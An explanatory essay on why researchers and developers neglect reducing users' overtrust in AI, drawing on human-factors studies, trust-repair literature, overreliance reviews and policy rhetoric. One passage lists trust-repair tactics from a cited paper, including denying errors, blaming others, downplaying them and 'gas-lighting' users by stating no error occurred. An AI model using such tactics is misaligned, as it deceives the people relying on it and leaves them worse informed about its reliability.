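# Why developers and researchers neglect reducing user overtrust in AI

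## What is overtrust in AI, and what would reducing it involve?

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) is trust that exceeds what an AI system can do. A student who pastes a chatbot's invented reference into an essay probably has some of it, and so does a driver who takes both hands off the wheel when the car only assists with steering. Overtrust is older than chatbots. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found it in cockpits and on ships, and they also found cases of too little trust. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, on the other hand, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, opens with both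 kinds of failure. A designer who tries to prevent only one of them can easily cause the other.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary comes from two papers. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, sorted what people do with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They defined misuse as overreliance, where people fail to monitor the machine properly or let it bias their decisions, and disuse as neglect, which they traced mostly to false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people around it, which can promote both misuse and disuse. So as early as 1997, the field's standard terms implied that the people who build and install a system are partly responsible for users' overreliance.

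Lee and See added the attitude behind the behaviour. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, such as acting on the output or handing over the task. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capabilities. A person overtrusts when their trust exceeds those capabilities and undertrusts when it falls short of them. (Lee and See call the shortfall "distrust", but later authors mostly prefer "undertrust".) Their advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

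A single level of trust can match a system's average ability and still be wrong for nearly every task, so Lee and See add two further properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. If a chatbot summarises well but does arithmetic badly, someone who trusts it "about 80%" for everything trusts its summaries too little and its arithmetic too much.

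It is useful to distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour, because either can occur without the other. Lee and See place trust in the middle of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to actions. Workload, time pressure and people's confidence in their own skill also affect the later links, so an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, *Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) recounts an experiment in which a robot behaved erratically and made odd requests. Participants judged it less reliable and less trustworthy but kept complying, even when that meant damaging property or leaking information. They overrelied on the robot, but it is much less clear that they overtrusted it, and a fix aimed only at their opinion of it might have changed nothing.

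Overreliance means accepting a wrong output or delegating a task the system cannot do well, regardless of how the person feels about it. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output or refusing help that would have improved the result.

### One hundred answers

Suppose an assistant gives a user 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The user accepts 76 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. Overreliance is the share of wrong answers the user accepts, here 15/20, or 75%. Underreliance is the share of right answers the user rejects, here 4/80, or 5%.

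This user makes 76 + 5 = 81 good decisions, counting each right answer accepted and each wrong answer rejected. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make 80, only one fewer.

If we now ask the user how satisfied they are, or how much they trust the assistant on a scale of one to seven, they will probably give a high score. If they believe every answer they accepted was right, they will think the assistant succeeded 91 times out of 100, when it actually succeeded 80 times. Their conclusion is reasonable given the errors they noticed, but because they missed others, answering the questionnaire honestly will not correct the score.

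The acceptance rate, which a company can get directly from its logs, is no better a measure. A more discerning user could accept all 80 right answers and only 11 wrong ones, for the same total of 91. The table compares that user with the original one and shows two ways the original user might change.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Overreliance | Underreliance | Good decisions |
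|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original user | 76 | 15 | 75% | 5% | 81 |
| Same number of acceptances, better judged | 80 | 11 | 55% | 0% | 89 |
| Original user, now warier of everything | 60 | 12 | 60% | 25% | 68 |
| Original user, now warier where the assistant errs | 74 | 5 | 25% | 7.5% | 89 |

The top two users could give the same trust scores and accept answers at the same rate. To tell them apart, someone has to know which answers were right and record what each user did with each one.

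The bottom two rows show what reducing overtrust has to achieve. General suspicion brings overreliance down from 75% to 60%, but it costs 16 right answers and leaves the user worse off by this count than blind acceptance would. Suspicion in the right places removes ten accepted errors at a cost of two right answers. (The count treats all mistakes as equal, which they rarely are. If a wrong answer is a drug dose and a rejected right answer means a minute spent looking it up, even the general suspicion may be a bargain.)

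Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, also argue that raising trust is a reasonable cure for disuse, since it makes people more willing to rely on AI. Lowering trust doesn't fix overtrust in the same way, because the user lacks the ability to spot reasons not to rely on a given output. They conclude that a healthy amount of distrust should exist alongside trust, and that researchers should treat it as a separate concept and measure it separately.

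### The evacuation robot

The user in the example didn't notice the 15 errors they accepted. People can also see a system fail and still trust it as much as before. Aroyo and colleagues mention both kinds of overtrust. The best-known demonstration of the second kind comes from a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had each participant follow a robot to a meeting room. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The robot was labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher steered it. For some participants, it went to the wrong room first and circled twice before going to the right one. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The participant then shut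 the door, filled in a survey and read a magazine article while the team filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was there, now lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it guide badly a few minutes before. Robinette had expected that half to ignore it.

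In this main experiment the robot did point to an exit, so following it was not a wrong decision in the sense of the 100 answers. Strikingly, though, the robot's poor performance minutes earlier made no visible difference to whether people followed it. A small follow-up, in which the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the door, is a clearer case of overreliance. Four of the six people in that version acted in ways that would have put them in serious danger in a real fire. Gizmodo reported that two squeezed past the furniture into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come in.

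This evidence has limits. The participants were mostly college students, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers themselves suggested less worrying explanations. Participants may have sensed that there was no real danger, been polite, or thought that following the robot was part of finishing the study. In the group's earlier tests in virtual environments, people did not follow a robot that had already made mistakes. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a later simulation in which participants chose between a robot and groups of people running towards a different exit, and most went with the crowd. A safer reading is that a label, an authoritative role and time pressure can together outweigh what someone has just learned about a machine's reliability, not that people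 will follow a broken robot anywhere. The researchers found that people turned away from the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself, and even then some kept following.

After seeing the result, Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said the team had set out to learn whether people would trust rescue robots, but that it might now be more important to ask how to stop people from trusting them too much.

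### Repair and dampening

*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) is one of the fullest attempts to describe what a system could do about excess trust. It adapts the psychologist John Gottman's research on married couples, which identified strategies that partners use to repair and dampen trust, to robots, a term it uses broadly enough to include software agents. Trust repair is what a system does to restore trust after a failure, and trust dampening is what it does to lower trust that has risen too far.

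Their model sorts situations, such as a translation assistant working on a legal contract, by whether the system predicts that it will fail and whether it then does.

- **It expects to fail and fails.** The assistant should lower expectations before it starts, for instance by warning that legal terms are a weak point. When the mistranslation comes to light, it can refer back to the warning.
- **It expects to fail and succeeds.** The warning turns out to be unnecessary. De Visser and colleagues don't regard this as altogether bad, since the user may have supervised more closely, but a system that keeps running itself down may lose trust it deserves.
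- **It doesn't expect to fail and fails.** Here the user needs repair, such as an apology or an explanation. The authors suspect that this may be the most frequent case.
- **It doesn't expect to fail and succeeds.** Nothing specific is necessary, though general openness about how the system works still helps.

They also give a table of 15 methods for repairing trust and 6 for dampening it. Five of the repair methods are apologies: a plain one, one with a promise to improve, one that blames another party, one that blames a process, and one delayed until the system next approaches a similar situation. Three are denials, with or without something else to blame. The system can also explain the cause of an error without admitting fault, assert its expertise, or play down the error's seriousness. The last entry is "gas-lighting", which here means stating that no error occurred. The table lists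 these methods without recommending them, but several could restore a user's trust while leaving the user worse informed than before.

The methods for dampening trust are more straightforward, and users can learn something about the system's limits from each of them if it is done truthfully. A system can warn that it may perform badly under current conditions, express low confidence in the task at hand, state what it cannot do, or describe the range of tasks and circumstances it can handle. It can also ask for help when it gets stuck, or warn a person in time to take over part of the work.

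The fifteen and six are counts of entries in one table, not measures of how much research each approach has received. The paper also lists transparency methods that can raise or lower trust, such as showing a history of errors and displaying the machine's uncertainty.

The more important difference between repair and dampening is what triggers them. Repair starts after the user has noticed a failure and is annoyed or has stopped using the system, so both sides know that a response is needed. Dampening, as de Visser and colleagues describe it, also covers two situations in which nobody has complained. In the first, the machine has made a mistake that the user didn't notice, and the system or its maker has to point it out to a satisfied person. In the second, the machine has made a lucky guess, and the system or its maker has to tell someone who has just received a correct answer not to count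 on getting another.

Users find it hard to tell when they have only been lucky. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an excursion, with no means of calling for help, and a dull drive to another village to check on the feeding. The robot worked almost without fault until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days, and the cat died if its owner had gone on the excursions. As the good days accumulated, trust rose quickly and participants checked less. Demonstrations of the robot's skill and reports from other owners had little or only a brief effect compared with the participants' own run of good days. Three weeks without an accident had felt like proof that the robot was reliable, and nothing in those weeks had prompted a complaint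 or called for an apology.

The same thing happens in the four cases above. Suppose the translation assistant makes an unexpected error and the user cannot read the original language. An engineer with the correct translation would classify this as an unexpected failure that calls for repair, but in the conversation it looks like a success that needs no response. A user's complaint would at least help the maker find the error. To dampen trust after an error the user hasn't noticed, the system or its maker must first discover the error independently.

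Of the 100 answers, the company that runs the assistant sees that the user accepted 91 and rejected nine. The rejections attract attention, and in four of them the user turned down a right answer, so a persuasive explanation would help. In the other five, the user was correct to refuse, and an explanation that changed their mind would cause overreliance. The 15 errors that the user accepted are among the 91 apparent successes, and the user won't complain about them.

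## Is reducing overtrust really neglected?

Researchers don't neglect trust in AI as a subject. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) mapped the field's publications and citations in *Twenty-four years of empirical research on trust in AI*. Their Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" returned 157 results for all years up to 2017, 1,140 for 2018 to 2020 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023.

It is harder to find out how much of this work addresses overtrust. Several teams have reviewed parts of the field, but their figures depend heavily on their search terms.

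### What trust researchers study

Benk and colleagues collected 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 in which researchers measured people's trust in AI. Judging by their titles, five of the ten most cited are about adoption, acceptance or consumers' intentions, for instance towards self-driving cars or chatbots in tourism. A sixth is about human-like features increasing trust in an autonomous vehicle. Only one title mentions trust calibration. The most cited article, with 9,120 citations, is the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, a technique for explaining individual predictions of a machine-learning model. Participants answered questions such as whether they would trust a given prediction, but the paper didn't define trust.

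On the other hand, these 1,156 articles cite Lee and See's review, which advises designing for appropriate trust, more often than any other work. About 26% cite it, while 10.6% cite the 1989 paper on the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of what makes people willing to use a new technology, and 10.0% cite Parasuraman and Riley's paper on misuse and disuse. At least a quarter of the field has therefore come across the warning against overtrust, though these researchers may not have acted on it.

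It would be a mistake to lean on these figures too hard.

Titles can be misleading. The reviewers also left out every study that measured reliance instead of trust, so research on overreliance hardly appears in their data. Excess trust is not on their own list of what the field overlooks. That list consists of perspectives from outside Western and richer countries, a deeper treatment of trust in each of the many areas where people now use AI, and research that goes beyond exploratory studies.

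Researchers' choice of method may matter more than their choice of topic. *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, a 2026 review of one application area, reports that surveys dominate the research, while experiments and studies that follow people over time are scarce. A survey can measure how much customers trust a robo-adviser but not how good the adviser is, so it can't show on its own whether they trust it too much.

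### From more than 1,000 papers to 18

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched for studies that had both pieces of information. They combined words for automated systems, such as "robot", "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence", with a list of trust terms: trust or reliability calibration, trust or reliability adjustment, warranted and unwarranted trust, appropriate trust, appropriate reliability, trust repair, overtrust and undertrust. Two searches, in August and November 2022, returned over 1,000 papers.

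To be included, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and report quantitative data from human participants. It also had to measure trust in some way, define or vary what the system could do, and relate the two. An experiment that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation did not qualify, because if nobody recorded how capable the system was, a rise in trust could be an improvement or a new case of overtrust.

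Wischnewski and colleagues kept 96 papers. Some of the 900 or so they excluded may still have addressed capability, because they also dropped duplicates, preprints, theses, qualitative work and pure theory.

Even among the 96, most researchers used measures that cannot show overtrust. The most common approach was to compare people's trust in a more reliable system with their trust in a less reliable one, and to call trust calibrated if the more reliable system scored higher. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 60%, and users expect 95% and 85%. Their trust would count as calibrated because they rank the systems correctly, even though they overestimate the weaker one by 25 percentage points. Other researchers calculated the correlation between trust and capability. This is better, but the correlation would still be perfect if users overestimated every system by exactly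 20 points.

A third approach is to work out how much a sensible person would rely on the system and then measure how far participants depart from that. In one experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues describe, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or hand it to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the experimenters could calculate the ideal number of images to hand over for an aid of a given reliability. Handing over 18 images could count as too many, and 10 as too few. Only 18 of the 96 papers included a behavioural measure of this kind. The reviewers point out that people may hand over work just to save effort, so the measure detects overreliance but not necessarily overtrust.

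The 96 papers reported 61 laboratory studies and 40 online studies, but no field studies. All but one of the online studies recruited through crowdsourcing panels such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Twenty-nine of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited students and eight recruited experts, even though several of the tasks, such as screening baggage, normally require training.

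Only two papers were about medicine. Among the papers they rejected, Wischnewski and colleagues noticed that various health researchers had tried to increase trust regardless of what the system could do. They speculate that people generally undertrust automation in health. That would make the aim more understandable, but the particular system in each study might still not have deserved the extra trust.

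Benk and colleagues found 69 articles on trust in AI from healthcare and medicine, so the shortage is not due to a lack of interest in medical AI. The two teams used different criteria and covered slightly different years, so 2 out of 69 is not a rate, but the contrast fits what Wischnewski's team noticed. The exception was automated driving, where they found many efforts to assess and reduce unwarranted trust.

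### Repair has a literature of its own

The search terms included "trust repair" but not "trust dampening", and a group of the 96 papers was about restoring trust after a malfunction. Trust repair is a young topic, at least in robotics, where *An Exploration of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* dates the first discussion of it to 2015. But it already has a systematic review and a meta-analysis, which is a study that pools the results of earlier experiments.

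*A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) covers 22 studies of human–robot interaction (HRI), selected from 566 search results. It includes only physical robots, not chatbots. Apologies were the most popular strategy, tested in 12 studies, followed by explanations and denials with five each and promises with three. These counts include only strategies tested individually, and many studies tested more than one strategy or used combinations.

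Three studies found that apologies repaired trust, two found that they didn't, and one found that they lowered it further. Explanations worked in one study and failed in five. Denials and promises each worked in one study and failed in one. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since several experiments found that apologizing promptly worked better than apologizing later.

Nineteen of the 22 studies measured trust or related behaviour, seven measured acceptance, three measured how human the robot seemed, and two measured performance. Esterwood and Robert have no category for whether the restored trust was deserved. A robot that won back more trust than its abilities justified would count as a success on most of these measures.

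Their later meta-analysis covers 22 studies with 3,763 participants and compares each repair strategy with doing nothing. (These may not be the same 22 studies, since the meta-analysis required a group that received no repair.) Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, a University of Michigan news article, reports that repair had a statistically significant but small effect. Apologies and explanations worked best. Esterwood told her that the effect was "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and that researchers needed to change direction.

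So the effort spent on repair has achieved little. That makes the imbalance with dampening look worse, but how large is it? *Trust dampening and trust promoting* (Huang and Li, 2024) reviews both sides. It uses "promoting" instead of "repair" because some people's trust is low from the start and no failure has damaged it. Huang and Li complain that the experiments on calibration remain fragmented and that most earlier researchers dealt with either overtrust or undertrust, but not both.

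No one appears to have published a systematic count of dampening studies. The claim that dampening receives less attention than repair therefore rests on the lack of dampening reviews like those that exist for repair. This is reasonable evidence that the field is less organised, but weaker evidence that few people do the work, because many who do it use a different word for it.

### The same work under the name of overreliance

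Someone counting papers on "trust dampening" could easily miss an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that a count of papers on "overreliance" would probably include. The experiment tested explanations and cognitive forcing, which means interface steps that make users think before they accept an AI's answer. Huang and Li list it under trust dampening, while Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, cite a 2021 paper by the same team among studies of reliance on AI advice.

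Ibrahim and colleagues write that studies of reliance on AI advice surged around 2020. They also cite two research reviews from Microsoft, one from 2022 on overreliance and one from 2024 on appropriate reliance on generative AI, so at least one large developer has paid researchers to study the problem.

The trust literature has been moving the same way. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) say that interest in calibrating trust at first grew more slowly than interest in promoting it, then rose sharply between 2012 and 2022. Their search for that period returned 1,697 records, and they kept 65 papers. Terms vary even among these papers, with 16 using "calibrated trust", eight "appropriate reliance" and six "warranted trust". Wischnewski's team also lists the move from trust to calibrated trust as a current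 trend, and says many researchers have recognised that raising trust is not enough.

However, not every study with "reliance" in its title is about overreliance. In many of these experiments, a participant gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers may record how often the final answer agrees with the AI, or how often the participant switches to the AI's answer. Neither number shows overreliance by itself, and neither does the acceptance rate for the 100 answers. For example, a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments published since 2018, rejected several studies because they measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

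Most of the experiments since 2020 involve models that predict a single label, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Ibrahim and colleagues found only a few recent studies of reliance on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and these mostly asked participants to judge whether factual statements were true or false. People use chatbots in very different ways. Someone drafting a business plan over 30 messages may accept the structure, reject two of the figures and absorb an assumption about the market without noticing it. They don't accept or reject a single answer at one moment, and there is often no agreed answer to compare the result with.

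Ibrahim and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI, Apple and the UK AI Security Institute, acknowledge that overreliance research is a well-established field but argue that it needs to become central to work on LLMs. Both can be true because the results of older experiments, though still useful, don't automatically carry over to long conversations.

### What 1,339 incidents can show

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Ibrahim and colleagues analysed 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. They gave each incident's title and description to three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with identical instructions. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed, which was the case for 147 incidents, or 11%. The yearly number of overreliance incidents rose between 2015 and 2025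 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents.

One author then labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' labels. The two sets matched in 78 cases. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.528, which the team calls moderate.

The published rates imply that the models and the author each labelled 37 incidents as overreliance, but agreed on only 26 of them. In the author's view, 11 of the models' 37 positive labels were wrong, as were 11 of their 63 negative labels. If those error rates held for the whole database, correcting the labels would remove about 44 of the 147 incidents and add about 208 others. The total would be around 310, more than double the published figure.

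This calculation shouldn't replace the original count, because it depends on one person's judgement of 100 cases and there is a problem with the sample. The researchers say they drew half of the 100 from incidents that the models had unanimously labelled as overreliance, which should give the models a positive rate of 50%, but the rate in the results is 37%. The calculation does show how imprecise the number 147 is. The researchers say the labels are good enough to describe trends, but that stronger claims would need more human raters and a larger sample.

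The definition is also broad, because the models' instructions covered cases where nobody supervised the AI and harm followed. Some of those are failures by the deployer, the organisation that put the system to use, and may not involve a user who trusted the AI too much. However, the database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported, so it would miss the 15 wrong answers that the user accepted in the earlier example of 100 answers.

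An incident count measures harm, so it gives a reason to study overreliance but cannot show whether people are already studying it.

### Where the gap is

Ibrahim and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence of overreliance on LLMs in practice and that known cases of harm are often isolated. They attribute this partly to the lack of valid ways to measure overreliance. This is plausible, since researchers can hardly count the errors users accept in conversations with no clear decision points. But evidence would also be scarce if the problem were small, and only studies of people using real products can show whether it is small or just poorly measured.

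Some work of this kind has begun. Ibrahim's team cites a 2025 study of ChatGPT use and emotional well-being and a 2026 study of how real-world LLM use may disempower people. Both subjects differ somewhat from how often users accept wrong answers. To measure that, researchers need real conversations and an independent check of which answers were right. Companies have the conversations, and some may well run such checks privately. Reviews of published papers would not include those checks, so the counts above are better evidence about researchers than about developers.

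Researchers do study excess reliance on AI, much of it under the names "overreliance" or "calibration", and this research has grown quickly. The claim of neglect is more accurate for trust dampening as a subject in its own right, which lacks the reviews and pooled results that trust repair has. It is most accurate for field studies and products already in use, where there is the least published evidence even though most people now encounter AI through such products.

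## Why is trust treated as something to build?

Researchers may treat trust as something to build partly because many of them start by asking why people don't use a new technology. To answer that, they measure how willing people are to use it, then look for what makes them more willing. Trust is an obvious candidate, and once it turns out to predict use, the natural next step is to study what increases trust. None of these studies requires researchers to find out how good the technology is. If they started by asking how many errors users miss, they would need to know that before running the study.

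### Trust as a condition of adoption

The Technology Acceptance Model belongs to the first kind of research. It uses people's beliefs about how useful and easy to use a system is to predict whether they will use it. It doesn't measure whether they are right about its usefulness.

Researchers studying online commerce similarly asked whether a consumer would trust an unfamiliar website enough to act on what it offered. McKnight and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure this for legal advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of risk warnings for health chatbots, adapts it into 11 statements about "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools". The responses are averaged into a single score that covers what people believe about chatbots and how willing they are to rely on them, share information with them and follow their advice. A participant who would follow any health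 advice from a chatbot would score near the top.

Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) begin *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* with the adoption view, calling user trust "a key element to fostering adoption". They reviewed 23 empirical studies and listed the design features that increased trust. Some relate to competence, such as repeatedly completing tasks well, but a virtual agent also gains trust by smiling, showing interest in the user or speaking at a lower pitch, all of which it can do while giving wrong answers. Bach and colleagues say they want to help "calibrate the user-AI relationship", but they also cite a growing number of researchers who see fostering and maintaining trust as the key to calibration. For Lee and See, calibration could just as well mean lowering trust.

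### From trustworthy AI to the trust gap

Policymakers adopted a related idea, "trustworthy AI". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, couldn't trace the term's origin but credits its early popularity to the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published a draft of its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018 and the final version in 2019. The United States, China and the European Union then built on the concept in proposed legislation.

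Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system or the people behind it. Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and a developer could achieve all three without anyone trusting the product more. In practice, the goals of making AI trustworthy and increasing trust in it have often merged. According to Peters and Visser, the main objective of such guidelines is to make AI trustworthy so that users will trust it more.

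Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the expert group, told the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that there was also a commercial hope. If buyers couldn't trust American and Chinese technology on ethical grounds, "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" could be a selling point in markets where Europe was otherwise losing.

Governments now openly connect trust with adoption. When Canada launched its national AI strategy in June 2026, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) said the country was among the slowest to adopt AI at scale and that this "risks undermining public trust". CoinGeek's *Canada launches ambitious national strategy to boost AI adoption* reports that the strategy aims to raise adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034, and quotes the prime minister, Mark Carney, as saying "We will build trust". His AI minister called trust "absolutely vital", according to Darpan's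 *Federal government's new AI strategy will emphasize trust, minister says* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence*, the Australian Government describes its task as speeding up AI use across its agencies "while maintaining the trust and confidence of the public".

Some business writing also treats low trust as an obstacle to AI adoption. Human Resources Director's *The hidden reason AI rollouts are falling short* (2026) attributes the shortfall to low trust, and reports that only 29% of consumers worldwide trust companies to use AI responsibly. Leibner's opinion piece *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution* (December 2026) warns business leaders that a "trust deficit" could lead to resistance and wasted investment.

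These statements are mostly about trust in institutions, such as trusting a company to protect people's data or a government to use AI fairly. Trusting a system's answers is different. An employee may think technology companies are reckless and still paste a chatbot's figures into a report without checking them. The 29% is therefore not evidence that people undertrust what AI tells them, and a campaign that raised it to 60% might not lead people to check those answers more often, and might even lead them to check less. Some of what governments mean by building trust is also sensible. Canada had said its strategy would include new privacy and online safety laws, which would give people better reasons to trust.

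### How a higher score comes to look like success

It is hard to say how far the policy language influences researchers, but their questionnaires show the same preference for more trust. The most common one in research on automation, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, has 12 statements, five of which measure distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add them to the rest, as Peters and Visser explain. A user who finds a system helpful but monitors it loses points for doing so, and may end up with the same middling total as someone who has no strong opinion. Another team's statistical analysis of responses to the checklist suggested that trust and distrust are two related attitudes, not opposite ends of one scale.

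Many researchers write their own questions instead. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters et al., 2023) describes scales that consist of one question, which amounts to asking people whether they trusted the system. *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) points out that no one can say whether a 3 or a 4 would be the appropriate amount of trust. Without a correct value for comparison, researchers can't tell whether an average of 4 out of 5 is too high, only whether it went up or down.

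Recording behaviour doesn't automatically solve this. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement and Trust Globally* (2025), trust was measured by how many points participants sent to an AI in an investment game. They had 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the AI decided how many to return. Participants knew that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points but not how it made decisions, so they had little basis for judging how many it was wise to send. People may also send money out of generosity, which is why Vereschak and colleagues advise against such games.

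Experiments on trust repair are designed around the goal of restoring trust. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) describes a simulated warehouse in which a person and a robot process ten boxes. The robot fetches a box, and the person checks its serial number against a display. Sometimes the robot brings the wrong box, and the team loses time and points. The robot then apologises or tries another repair strategy, and the participant answers questions about trust. After three errors, no strategy had fully restored people's opinion of the robot's ability or integrity.

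In the repair framework, that result is disappointing because the goal is to return trust to its level before the failure, whether or not the robot deserved it. But a participant who has seen three errors in a task of ten boxes has learned something true about the robot, and an apology does not make it better at reading serial numbers. Esterwood wants effective repair because people need to accept robots for them to be useful. He also notes that when denials work, they probably do so by misinforming people.

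### When an explanation raises trust

Explainable AI, the field that develops ways for people to understand a model's outputs, has a similar starting point. Many of its researchers assume that explanations increase trust, which Kästner and colleagues named the explainability-trust hypothesis. Some experiments have found that explanations increase trust, while others have found that they decrease it or have no effect. A decrease could be desirable, since an explanation can reveal that a model reached its answer for a bad reason. The paper that introduced LIME included an example of this, but its general case for explanations was that they help in "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided that they are faithful and intelligible.

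In a hypothetical case, a city council gives its clerks an assistant that recommends whether to grant parking permits. Of 50 recommendations, 10 are wrong, mostly because the assistant has an old address for the applicant. The council then adds a one-sentence explanation to each recommendation, such as "This address is inside the permit zone."

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
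| Average trust score (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Recommendations accepted (of 50) | 40 | 46 |
| Right recommendations accepted (of 40) | 36 | 38 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | 4 | 8 |
| Good decisions (of 50) | 42 | 40 |

The explanation for an outdated address sounds as sensible as the one for a current address, so the clerks stop looking addresses up. Trust and acceptance have both risen, and the clerks now turn down fewer eligible applicants. A researcher who stopped after the second row would report that explanations work, because only the last two rows show that overreliance has doubled from 40% to 80% and that the clerks make worse decisions overall.

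Only the numbers are invented. Visser and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues that describes several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions even when the predictions were wrong.

A trust score can also mislead in the opposite direction. Peters and Visser consider a feature that helps people spot a chatbot's mistakes. The feature could work whether trust then fell, stayed the same, or even rose because people felt safer using answers they could check.

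### Why it is harder to study a reduction

A researcher who wants to show that a warning lowers excess trust needs a record of which outputs were right, which a study of trust-building can do without. The definition of overtrust makes this record necessary, but in many laboratory studies the experimenters already have it, because the "AI" is a mock-up whose answers they wrote themselves. Even so, of the 25 papers in Vereschak and colleagues' survey that recorded relevant behaviour, only four broke the results down by whether the system was correct. In the laboratory, this omission looks more like habit than necessity. In a real workplace or a long conversation with a chatbot, finding out which outputs were right can cost more than the rest of the study.

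The experimenter also needs participants who already overtrust the system. Staging a failure takes a minute, but making someone complacent may take weeks of good results, and 29 of the 83 studies in the same survey lasted an hour or less. Showing participants an unusually good run of answers can speed this up, but the result may not apply to habits that people form over months. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers this difficulty has put off.

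*Adjust for Trust* (2025) shows one way to deal with both problems. Participants made a series of decisions with an AI assistant. After each one, the researchers told them the correct decision and asked them to rate their trust in the AI out of ten. The assistant then changed its behaviour according to the person's current level of trust, so a high score was a reason to intervene rather than the goal.

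Finally, reviewers of a study that aims to reduce trust have to accept a fall in trust as a good result. The idea that they don't is conjecture, and testing it would require comparing completed studies with published ones. Journals and conferences have published many experiments in which explanations or apologies failed to raise trust, which is some reason to doubt the strongest version of the idea. But those experiments still aimed to raise trust, whereas researchers who want to reduce it have to persuade reviewers that this is a worthwhile goal.

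The evidence about funding is also indirect. Metzinger told university leaders that large technology firms pay for academic work on AI ethics to create an illusion of action and stall regulation, according to Times Higher Education. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, calls such funding an obvious conflict of interest. Both are discussing ethics in general, and neither compares the questions and results of industry-funded trust experiments with those of other experiments, which would be needed to show that funding affects trust research. Microsoft's reviews of overreliance are a small piece of evidence against such an effect.

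### Is more trust a sensible goal?

In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk about public life that predates the present interest in AI, the philosopher Onora O'Neill disputes three common claims: that trust has declined, that we should have more of it, and that we should rebuild it. Pollsters ask whether people trust teachers or politicians, but she thinks a sensible person would reply, "To do what?" That person might trust a certain teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. An average level of trust leaves out these judgements about whom to trust with what. O'Neill calls more trust a stupid aim because some people don't deserve it, and the investors who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much. She says the aim should be "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

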